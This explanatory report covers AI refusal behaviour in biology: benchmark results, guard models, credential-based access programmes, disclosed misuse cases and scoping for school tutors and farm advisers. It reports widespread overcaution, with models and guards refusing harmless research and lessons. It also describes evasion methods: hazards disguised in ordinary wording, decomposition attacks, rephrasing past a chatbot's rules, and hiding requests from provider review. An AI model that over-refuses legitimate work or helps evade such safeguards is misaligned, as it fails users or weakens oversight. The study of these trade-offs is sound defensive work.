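These scores can also change within weeks. SecureBio first tested four leading models in May and repeated the test on July 2 with the same prompts and graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Google's filter produced almost all of Gemini's refusals in July and none in May.

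RefusalBench shows a change in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks. It refused no more of the dual-use tasks, because the earlier versions already refused all of them. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. Their test doesn't include jailbreaks, though, and Anthropic defends a wide safety margin partly on the grounds that it makes disguised requests harder to get through. The extra refusals might have added some protection that RefusalBench can't detect.

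Refusals also depended on the type of task. On human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. This fits a policy that is stricter about making things than about understanding them, but it leaves the models close to useless for an enzyme designer working on an ordinary human protein.

Much of this behaviour probably comes from filters around the models. Of the 2,223 strict refusals by Claude models, 2,218 came with the same general safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their results as measuring the service a customer gets, including the filters.

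### One model, four very different error rates

Different tests of GPT-5.5 give very different answers to the question of how often it refuses harmless biology:

| Test | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| *BioTIER*: questions across biology | about 2% or less |
| OpenAI's own test: harmless prompts, without the monitoring system | 8.3% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal: routine research tasks | about 44% |
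| RefusalBench: protein design with human targets | 57.9% |

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of requests in each test. The harmless questions in *BioTIER* are generally shorter and more conceptual than its risky ones, and many resemble what a student might ask. The requests in the last two tests are for professional work. OpenAI also tests the model without its filters, whereas a filter caused 40 of the 44 percentage points in BioSecBench-Refusal. A school publisher and a protein-design company could therefore use the same model and disagree about whether it refuses too much.

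Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in RefusalBench, including on 91.5% of the harmless tasks, but it refused fewer than 30% of the risky prompts in *BioTIER*. Different versions or hosting services may explain the difference, but neither benchmark shows whether they do. A deployer would do better to test the exact service it plans to buy, using its own users' questions, than to rely on a published ranking.

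### When the wording hides the danger

In both of those benchmarks, most of the risky requests are stated openly. BioSecBench-Refusal has a harder test, in which the routine tasks come from published research and the risky ones look like research but conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the risky ones. Nearly every combination of model and agent software refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the risky ones.

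The wording of the tasks explains this result. Ordinary papers about disease are full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the specialists avoided obvious warning words when they wrote the risky tasks. A filter that reacts to vocabulary will therefore refuse more of the harmless tasks than the risky ones. Systems that refused more harmless tasks also tended to refuse more risky ones (*r* = 0.91). The gap between the two refusal rates was wider for tasks that needed more laboratory containment, up to the third of the four biosafety levels. The fourth level had too few tasks to support a conclusion.

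The stricter models refused RefusalBench's 15 harmful prompts, where the danger was obvious, nearly every time, so the comparison doesn't show that providers worry more about honest science than about weapons. But BioSecBench-Refusal shows that the same systems offer much less protection against someone who describes a dangerous project in ordinary language. Such people may be rare, but providers have the most reason to fear them.

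LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the risky tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small, and filters blocked so many requests that few were left for the agents to judge. Asking for a judgement also seems to have made GPT-5.5 refuse more routine tasks. In one setup, the filter blocked 40% of them and the model itself refused another 20%. When LatchBio simply asked for the work, the model itself refused about 4%.

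Closer reading by a model may therefore help, but the evidence so far is weak. The specialists who wrote the tasks knew where each hazard was, an advantage no real reviewer has.

### Guard models on their own

Companies that run an open-weight model often add a guard model, a separate classifier that anyone can download, to screen requests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six of these on 33 of the risky tasks and 40 of the routine ones. Each guard judged every task three times, and the majority decided. LatchBio gives both error rates for four of them:

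| Guard model | Risky tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Only Llama Guard 4 blocked a larger share of risky tasks than of routine ones, and it still blocked more than half of the legitimate research. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, scores each request and lets the user choose the threshold for blocking. No threshold would have helped much, because the average score was about 14 times higher for routine tasks than for risky ones.

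The guards' reasons were often wrong even when their decisions were right. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to the risky tasks. It labeled most of the threats it caught as misuse of computer code. Another guard labeled a project to control malaria as sexual content. Five of the six guards refused that project, and four refused work on a diagnostic test for Ebola. A correct block with an irrelevant reason gives a deployer little assurance, since it probably depends on a feature that the next dangerous request won't share.

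The guard called gpt-oss-safeguard outputs its reasoning, which makes its errors easier to understand. On the risky tasks, this reasoning usually mentioned dual-use concerns or the policy the guard had been given, but the guard still labelled the task harmless in 84% of its attempts. It labelled the malaria project risky on the grounds that specific engineering help would provide too much uplift, even though its reasoning mentioned the project's defensive purpose.

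This was a hard test for the guards. Most of them are built to screen general chat for many kinds of harm, and only two could accept LatchBio's biosecurity policy. They also had to read long files of biological data, which caused one of them to produce meaningless repetition. The results are weak evidence of how well a guard would catch someone who openly asks for a weapon, and they don't measure the systems at large providers. OpenAI describes its own monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, but has trained it specially for these risks and uses other safeguards alongside it. A small organisation that downloads a guard and assumes it covers biology has much less protection.

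### Is the trade-off fixed?

OpenAI has published biology scores for several models in a row, which makes it possible to see whether safety and usefulness always move in opposite directions. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every column. They describe the model alone, without the monitoring system:

| Model | Severe requests: safe answers | Dual-use requests: safe answers | Harmless requests: not refused |
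|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

The score on harmless requests had already dropped from 0.848 for GPT-5.2 to 0.696 for GPT-5.4. It recovered by Sol, but unsafe answers also rose, as described earlier, so a reader in July could have concluded that OpenAI was only moving along a fixed trade-off.

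Astra doesn't fit that account, because it beats GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in all three columns. Compared with Sol, it refuses slightly more harmless requests but gives far fewer unsafe answers. Per 1,000 requests of each kind, wrongful refusals rose from 11 to 22, while unsafe answers fell from 57 to 2 on severe requests and from 89 to 30 on dual-use ones. Most people would accept that trade, and OpenAI credits it partly to training aimed at places where earlier models had drawn the line badly.

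OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since its tests change. Sol's scores are the same in the July and September cards, so this test probably didn't change. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the prompts and graded the answers. SecureBio's independent tests of Sol and Astra, described earlier, found the same pattern but larger errors.

Astra scores 0.977 for safe answers when its stricter boundary for high-risk users applies. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless requests Astra refuses under that boundary, which would matter a lot to a scientist whose account OpenAI had flagged by mistake.

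Other providers have reduced one kind of error without making the other much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the risky prompts in July than in May, while its score on harmless ones changed by at most about two points. LatchBio found that an updated version of Grok 4.6 did better on BioSecBench-Refusal than any other model it had tested, based on a combined score for refusing hazardous requests and completing routine work. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much stricter with no measured benefit.

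The trade-off is therefore not fixed. But the remaining errors are mostly in professional research and disguised requests, where labels are hardest to agree on, so progress there may be slower.

### What can novices do with the answers?

The harm from refusing too few biology requests is harder to see than the harm from refusing too many, because people who are refused unnecessarily complain. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of this less visible harm in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by testing how much AI helps people with little biology experience. "In silico" means that participants did everything on a computer.

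Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, either with or without AI. The tasks came from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those working with AI could use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

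Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio doesn't show how often either group was correct. An increase from 5% to 21% correct and one from 20% to 83% would both be roughly fourfold, but the second would be far more alarming.

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison overstates how close the novices came to expertise. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that more skilful users could have got more help.

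Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. They could also choose among models with very different boundaries. In *BioTIER*, o3 refused 73% of risky prompts, while the Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 10%.

None of this shows that the participants could have made anything dangerous. They answered questions and wrote code, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't hide from them whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. *BioTIER* cites a randomised trial in which novices tried virology-related laboratory procedures with or without models from mid-2025. It found no statistically significant overall benefit from AI, although there were signs of progress on some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

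On this evidence, a loose boundary gives novices a good deal of knowledge that once required training, but perhaps not much ability to use it in a lab. The help that produced the fourfold improvement is also available to a student trying to understand a difficult paper, who loses it if an overly strict boundary makes the system refuse.

One provider's strictness has limited effect if people can go elsewhere. In *BioTIER*, the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Refusal can still help, because the most permissive models tend to be less capable and the benchmark counts a wrong answer the same as a right one. But the strict provider's users bear the full burden of its wrongful refusals, while the public gets only part of the protection. SecureBio proposes that all developers agree on a minimum standard. That would be easiest to justify for the Catastrophe Avoidance tier,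 which covers so little of biology that refusing it should hardly affect ordinary students or most researchers.

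## When the words are the same, should the answer depend on who asks?

A shared minimum standard could cover the most catastrophic topics, but it wouldn't settle how to handle other dual-use research. For those requests, a provider could check who is asking as well as what they ask.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the text alone can't settle these cases. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask it, and so could someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity. A filter that reads only the text has to treat identical questions alike, so it will be wrong about one of these users however accurate it becomes. Because users can lie about their reasons, Wybitul wants evidence from outside the chat that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional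 affiliation or a government certificate.

### How access controls would work

The provider would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories with help from experts. Existing lists mostly name whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would break the knowledge about each one into pieces and judge how often people use each piece for harmless and harmful work.

Each category would then get its own verification requirement. In Wybitul's illustration for pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Identity checks cost under $2 per user and are mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

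While the model writes, a classifier would check whether the answer falls into a restricted category. If it clearly does and the user lacks the required credential, the system would refuse and name that credential. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before showing it.

The classifier could be a text filter like Anthropic's. Wybitul also suggests storing each subject's knowledge in a separate module of the model, much as GRAM does, and checking the user's credentials whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Wybitul hadn't tested this design.

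### Would they solve the dilemma?

The title of Wybitul's paper is too strong, but he makes a good argument about requests that providers already refuse. If verification only unlocks those requests, an honest user can accept the refusal, as now, or apply for access, and nobody is worse off. This assumes that the provider leaves the boundary unchanged for everyone else. In practice, a provider that can send frustrated virologists to an access programme may feel less pressure to narrow a block that also affects students.

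Requiring credentials for answers that people can now get freely makes some users worse off. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Both this estimate and Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions are averages over people who mostly ask about other things. For a biology tutor in the week its pupils study infection, the share of queries affected could be close to 100%.

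Wybitul's example also belongs in an ordinary lesson. A student who asks why the flu vaccine changes every year needs to learn that antibodies recognise proteins on the virus's surface and that those proteins change. Under the illustrative categories, the tutor might demand a biosafety certificate before explaining this. The categories are only a sketch, but they again restrict access by subject when they should restrict it by level of detail.

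Access controls are meant to make up for classifiers' mistakes, but they also depend on those classifiers. A classifier has to flag a request as sensitive before the system can ask for a credential, so a dangerous project described in ordinary language might never trigger the check. Wybitul acknowledges the related difficulty that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into pieces that harmless work also needs.

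### What the current programmes unlock

OpenAI's trusted access for biology began as a small scheme for institutions that already had service agreements (OpenAI, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*). The company now runs one programme that loosens the limits on its ordinary models (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*) and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*).

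| Programme | Who can get access | What it unlocks | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | More detailed dual-use answers from OpenAI's ordinary models | Monitoring, and blocks on the highest-risk help |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | Approved organisations | A specialised model for everyday research, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments | Stricter monitoring than in the Research tier |
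| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | Organisations that pass a further review | More capable models for frontier research | Biological safeguards specific to the tier |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted organisations, at first only in the US | Claude Mythos 5.1, with safeguards suited to professional research | All of Anthropic's other safeguards |

Applicants to OpenAI's trusted access programme must prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply for their organisation. The research they describe must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a university course might qualify. The organisation must also have channels for reporting misconduct and controls on insiders, name someone to oversee the access, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects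 misuse.

These conditions give OpenAI much of what reviewers have under US research policy, and it can suspend access without a refund. But OpenAI approves a type of use in advance, while a research panel examines a particular experiment.

GPT-Rosalind has similar requirements. During its preview, applicants had to complete a government ID check and supply basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits approved use to internal work by authorised staff, so a school publisher couldn't build a biology tutor on GPT-Rosalind.

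Anthropic originally planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for trusted researchers, but the programme that followed instead uses safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. The announcement gives much less detail about eligibility than OpenAI's application does. Vetted organisations can now also get the next model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

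Proving your credentials for one purpose doesn't necessarily get you access for another. In August, Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to scientists whose laboratory head could prove they held a position at an academic or nonprofit research institution. The offer didn't exempt biologists and chemists from Fable's block on professional research.

### A stricter boundary for some users

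OpenAI can also tighten the limits for people who never applied for anything by switching on GPT-6 Astra's more conservative boundary. It decides when to do this mainly from the account's activity.

In biology, OpenAI looks for signs such as repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy forbids. It may respond by monitoring the account more closely, moving it to a stricter configuration, suggesting that the user apply for trusted access, or banning the account. In cybersecurity, the conservative boundary blocks most of the dual-use requests that the standard one allows. For high-risk cybersecurity users, OpenAI has also given its monitoring systems more context from other conversations (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

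When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, Astra applies stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Biology isn't one of the categories OpenAI lists, so these rules shouldn't stop a teenager from learning about viruses.

Applicants for trusted access know that OpenAI is assessing them and can offer evidence, but someone whose account OpenAI has marked as high-risk may notice only that the model has become less helpful.

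### Five cases involving working scientists

The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are a useful test of what credentials can establish. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | What Claude contributed | How the classifiers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
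| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Collecting and optimising components of animal venoms | Help with building the collection and the design software | Mostly did not intervene |
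| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Research help and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

Each project had a plausible benefit. The bird flu research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and the venom project aimed to produce painkillers and antidepressants. The smallpox-related proposal was about weakening a virus, which is partly why the classifiers allowed it, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

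Anthropic was suspicious largely because of the users' circumstances and their concealment. Some reached Claude through resellers or through servers that hid their location. In the first case, the grant application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That might point to a weapons programme, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be secretive about unpublished work.

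Anthropic didn't have to resolve these doubts to ban the accounts in the venom and toxin cases, because the accounts had broken its rules on supported regions. The bans had limited effect. In the first case, the operator of the reselling platform was back within days, and the platform used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

These scientists already had much of what an access programme requires, including expertise, an institution and a stated purpose. Even an honest answer about purpose might not be enough. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. Such a researcher could truthfully pass every check on identity and purpose.

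Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through trusted access programmes. The cases support its argument that classifiers can't reliably infer intent in highly technical dual-use work. They are weaker evidence that trusted access would do better, since none of these scientists had gone through such a programme. A programme would probably have rejected them because of where they worked, without assessing their intent.

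A rule based on institutions would also catch a lot of harmless research. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Location is easier to check than intent but, like nationality under the June export controls, is a poor substitute for intent.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggests that these may be the most worrying cases in the document. Anthropic, however, doesn't take them as evidence of an imminent threat, and it estimates that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited uplift. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions to protect them.

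### When harmless pieces add up

Most of the small questions that make up a large project look ordinary on their own. Wybitul calls it a "decomposition attack" when someone deliberately exploits this by splitting a request that a model would refuse into questions it would answer. A classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time can classify every question correctly and still fail to detect the project.

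In one of Anthropic's cases outside biology, a user in Russia asked Claude for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, all routine tasks for a purchasing manager. Together, the requests showed an effort to obtain goods for government and defence customers while avoiding European trade controls.

Reviewing a whole account can reveal a risk that a single question would not. Suppose one user in a million has a harmful project that involves six kinds of question. This user has a 90% chance of asking each kind in a given month, compared with 10% for an ordinary user. Asking one kind multiplies the odds of a harmful project by nine, to about nine in a million. If the questions are independent, asking all six kinds multiplies the odds by 9⁶, or about 531,000, and raises the probability from one in a million to about 35%.

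But a person's questions aren't independent, because people ask about what they work on. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a legitimate researcher in the same field, just as likely as the harmful user to ask each kind of question. Among a million users, about 531 of these researchers would ask all six kinds, along with roughly one ordinary user. The probability that an account that asks all six belongs to the harmful user falls to about 0.1%.

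A reviewer can use an account's history to distinguish people with a serious project from people with a passing question, but it is much less useful for telling which projects are harmful. To judge that, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as a verified institution, signs of concealment or a clear progression toward a harmful result.

The provider also has to keep conversations long enough to connect them. Since June, Anthropic has generally required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. That would probably cover much of a project like the bird flu researcher's, which involved thousands of messages over several weeks, but in a slower project, the early messages could be deleted before the later ones are sent.

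### What the checks cost users

Keeping conversations puts privacy at risk, especially when the provider also knows users' real identities. A company could end up with a record of named scientists' unpublished ideas, which could leak or be used for surveillance. Wybitul recommends clear policies and auditing tools that protect privacy. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the retained data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

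Business customers wanted more than this. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Eligible customers could use the model without data retention until the system was ready. This arrangement suits a hospital that worries about a rogue employee, but it offers less protection if the organisation itself is the problem. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform used a service without data retention to hide the content of its requests.

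Reviewing accounts can also cast suspicion on innocent people. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work. It responds by expanding trusted access to give legitimate users another way to get help. In cybersecurity, individuals can verify their identity and apply, but the biology programme accepts only organisations, so an independent biologist whom OpenAI flags by mistake can't use it.

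A deployer can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI restrict one suspicious user instead of the whole product. For a school publisher, this could keep an AI tutor running when one pupil is flagged, but it also lets OpenAI track each pupil's questions over time.

The programmes are hardest to enter for people without an established institution behind them. OpenAI has a plan for academic laboratories, but it covers only US universities, and the head of the laboratory has to apply. Laboratories elsewhere need their institution to have a business agreement with OpenAI. Wybitul recognises that some countries don't offer the certificates a provider might demand, and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve some people manually in the meantime.

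OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects such as disease surveillance and pandemic preparedness. This could help a public-health team with a suitable project, but it does little for a student who wants to understand a difficult paper.

Providers can reply that people outside these programmes still get the standard answers. That is a good reply if those answers cover textbook material and general explanations, because most students then lose very little. In professional dual-use research, letting the answer depend on who asks is better than refusing everyone, but it may exclude some people with urgent reasons to ask. A scientist at a small public laboratory in a poorer country might be among the first to study an outbreak, yet have neither a business agreement with OpenAI nor a certificate that a provider recognises.

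## How can a chemistry tutor, a farm adviser or a biology tutor set its scope?

Few school publishers or farm charities will need vetted access. They build on a provider's standard model. Within its limits, these deployers write the product's instructions, choose the textbooks or official guidance it draws on, and can add their own topic filter. They also set the level of detail, decide when to refer a user to a person, and handle complaints about wrong refusals.

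These choices mostly narrow what a model will answer. OpenAI trains its models to put system instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. A publisher can therefore tell a chemistry tutor not to discuss football, and the tutor should follow that instruction even if a pupil argues. If the publisher told the tutor to ignore OpenAI's limits on virology, the instruction should have no effect, and OpenAI's separate monitoring would still apply if the model followed it.

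### What a developer sees when the provider blocks a request

A pupil's question can pass the publisher's own filter and still trigger the provider's. If Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 blocks a request through the API and the publisher hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic returns a reason for stopping with the code 200, the standard web code for success. Software that checks only for error codes would treat the block as a normal answer and might show the pupil an empty box. The publisher's software has to check the reason for stopping, then either explain the block or pass the question to another model.

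OpenAI responds in stages, according to its *Safety checks*. It may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks, so the pupil waits longer and may get no answer. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A publisher could therefore lose its tutor because of a few persistent users.

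To avoid this, a developer can use the per-person identifier described above, which OpenAI calls a `safety_identifier` and recommends but doesn't require. The developer should hash the user's email address or account name, which means turning it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session ID. After OpenAI blocks an identifier for a clear violation, every later request with it returns an "identifier blocked" error.

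OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, and it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A pupil blocked by mistake may therefore lose the tutor permanently, so the publisher needs another way to serve that pupil. Each pupil also needs a separate identifier, because if thirty share a classroom login, one of them could get all of them blocked.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke any rules. A publisher should tell pupils this when a single answer is withheld, because a 14-year-old could easily read the notice as an accusation. Developers can report repeated wrong blocks to OpenAI with the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. A pupil won't have most of these, so the product should log them automatically.

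### How well do assistants keep to one subject?

The cheapest way to set a scope is to write it into the product's instructions. Lei and colleagues tested how well this works with their 21 single-purpose assistants. They also rewrote the off-topic questions to look like ones the assistant should answer:

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
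|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The open-weight models averaged about 92% for on-topic questions and 64% for plain off-topic ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The table still shows how much a publisher could lose by switching to a cheaper model, even with the same instructions.

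The high acceptance rates are less reassuring than they look because the test left out doubtful questions, which a chemistry tutor is most likely to refuse wrongly. ChatGPT wrote the on-topic questions, 50 for each assistant in English, and Lei and colleagues kept only those that three annotators all considered on topic.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question that told the model to return to its instructions. With the reminder, Llama refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions and 85.4% of disguised ones, and it still accepted 98.3% of on-topic ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had accepted 96.7% of on-topic questions without the reminder, refused nearly half of them with it. A publisher that added the reminder to its tutor and tested it only on off-topic questions would miss these wrong refusals.

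Instructions may work even less well when the model also reads images, which matters for a farm adviser that accepts photographs of diseased leaves. In *Steering to Say No* (2026), models given only written instructions often refused almost none of the out-of-scope questions. The paper's method, which adjusts the model's activations, beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. Deployers using a model through a company's API usually can't apply this method because they don't have access to the activations.

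In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers and other educators had set up for their students and colleagues. In 16.6% of the conversations, the chatbot did something its instructions explicitly forbade. One example is a chatbot that must never write a student's essay but produces a full draft after the student rephrases the request twice. Factual errors were less common, at 10.1%. Drifting off task and refusing a legitimate question each occurred in at most a tenth of conversations.

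Liu and colleagues then added a wrapper to ten of the chatbots, which restated the main rules at every turn. It told the chatbot to respect the teacher's limits and their exceptions, and not to invent further prohibitions. Among 200 college students who tried either the original or the wrapped version, breaches occurred in 12.1% of conversations with the original and 5.0% with the wrapped version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 13 percentage points, so the benefit could be small. The wrapped chatbots also gave away full solutions somewhat more often (9.8% compared with 6.0%).

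The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model labelled nearly all these conversations and the students in the experiment were playing roles. Many of the broken rules presumably concerned teaching style rather than danger. Even so, a teacher's written rule failed in roughly one in six conversations, which is too often for any rule whose failure could hurt someone.

Harmless drift may be a smaller problem in schools than these tests suggest. More than 10,000 students took part in a trial of *EdChat*, the South Australian Department for Education's general chatbot for schools, and 94% of their interactions concerned curriculum subjects. A school can tolerate some chat about football, but it has more reason to worry about a pupil who tells a chatbot about a crisis. EdChat's filter can alert the principal, but nobody monitors the chats in real time, and an alert triggered in the evening may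 not reach the school until the next day. The chatbot itself therefore has to immediately tell such a pupil where to get help.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

A farm adviser has good reason not to rely on instructions alone, because a wrong dose can do damage even when everyone means well. In the KrishokChat benchmark, Reza and colleagues gave six models the correct official passage and asked about treatments, but between 4.05% and 7.00% of the answers still contained chemical details that the passage didn't support. In an exploratory test, fine-tuning a model on farming data also made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests, so a deployer that fine-tunes should test refusals again.

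KrishokTech, the Bengali farm adviser, therefore puts fixed rules before and after the model. One rule prompts users to name their crop if the question doesn't. Reza and colleagues tested it on 200 real questions, and it stopped all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through. To test the dosage check, they inserted 118 errors into answers they had already verified. The check removed 114 of the errors and left all 38 correct answers unchanged. It covers only doses, so an answer could still contain bad advice about when to spray.

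They also measured how much rules add to protective instructions. Of 280 requests designed to get unsafe advice, 147 succeeded against a small model with neutral instructions and 30 against the same model with protective ones. The rules that run before the model would have stopped 17 of those 30. The rules worked only because the system first converted dialect and Latin-script spellings into standard Bengali. With that step, the rules recognised all 85 high-risk requests, compared with 1 without it.

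Limiting the sources to the farmer's crop was harder. In 36.5% of 400 difficult queries, an open search returned at least one passage about a different crop. Naming the crop in the search reduced this only to 30.25%. A final filter removed every remaining mismatch it could recognise, but when Reza and colleagues read 30 of the filtered lists, four still contained plants it couldn't recognise. The researchers also assumed that the system had identified the right crop.

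Another safeguard is to have a person review the answer before the user sees it. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for Ghana that drafts pest advice and checks it against databases of registered pesticides and crop growth stages. A local extension officer, who advises farmers for the government, then approves or corrects the draft. In a simulation with 1,240 cases, about 6% of the system's responses broke at least one policy rule, so officers would have violations to correct.

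Singh and colleagues call farm extension services in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa "severely under-resourced", so farmers may lose their crops while waiting for an officer. To save officers' time, Li and colleagues let the system reuse approved advice when a new case has the same crop, type of pest and growth stage and is similar enough in other respects. The system reused advice for about 60% of the simulated queries. Farmers then get advice quickly, but the officer approved it for a different farmer's field.

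### The three products, worked through

A request to one of these products can end in four ways. The table gives typical cases:

| Product | Answer | Answer in general terms | Refer to a person or official source | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry tutor | Why chlorine makes water safe to drink; what hazard symbols mean; which kinds of household product people must not mix; the history of chemical weapons | How nerve agents affect the body; why some substances explode | Whether an experiment is safe to do → the teacher and school safety guidance; possible exposure → emergency services | Help with making, obtaining or releasing a poison or explosive |
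| Farm adviser | How to recognise a pest; how to read a pesticide label; when the label allows people back into a sprayed field; how to store fertiliser safely | Why insecticides can poison people; why the law restricts some fertilisers | A dose without an official source → the label or an extension officer; a suspected reportable disease → a vet or the authorities; poisoning → emergency services | Off-label doses or mixtures; harming people or animals; turning farm supplies into weapons; getting round purchase checks |
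| Biology tutor | How vaccines work; why flu vaccines change; how diseases spread; how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics | What a paper on a dangerous virus found and why it matters, without its methods | Practical work with microbes → the teacher; personal symptoms → a doctor | Help with growing, altering or spreading a dangerous organism |

These are starting points, and some requests need two of the responses. For example, a pupil who asks about a school experiment should get an explanation of the reaction and a reminder that the teacher decides whether to do the experiment.

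The chemistry tutor can use a syllabus to settle many questions in the first column. AQA, an English exam board, includes the use of chlorine to sterilise drinking water in its GCSE chemistry course, which pupils usually finish at 16. A tutor that refused to discuss chlorine could not help them prepare for exam questions on this topic.

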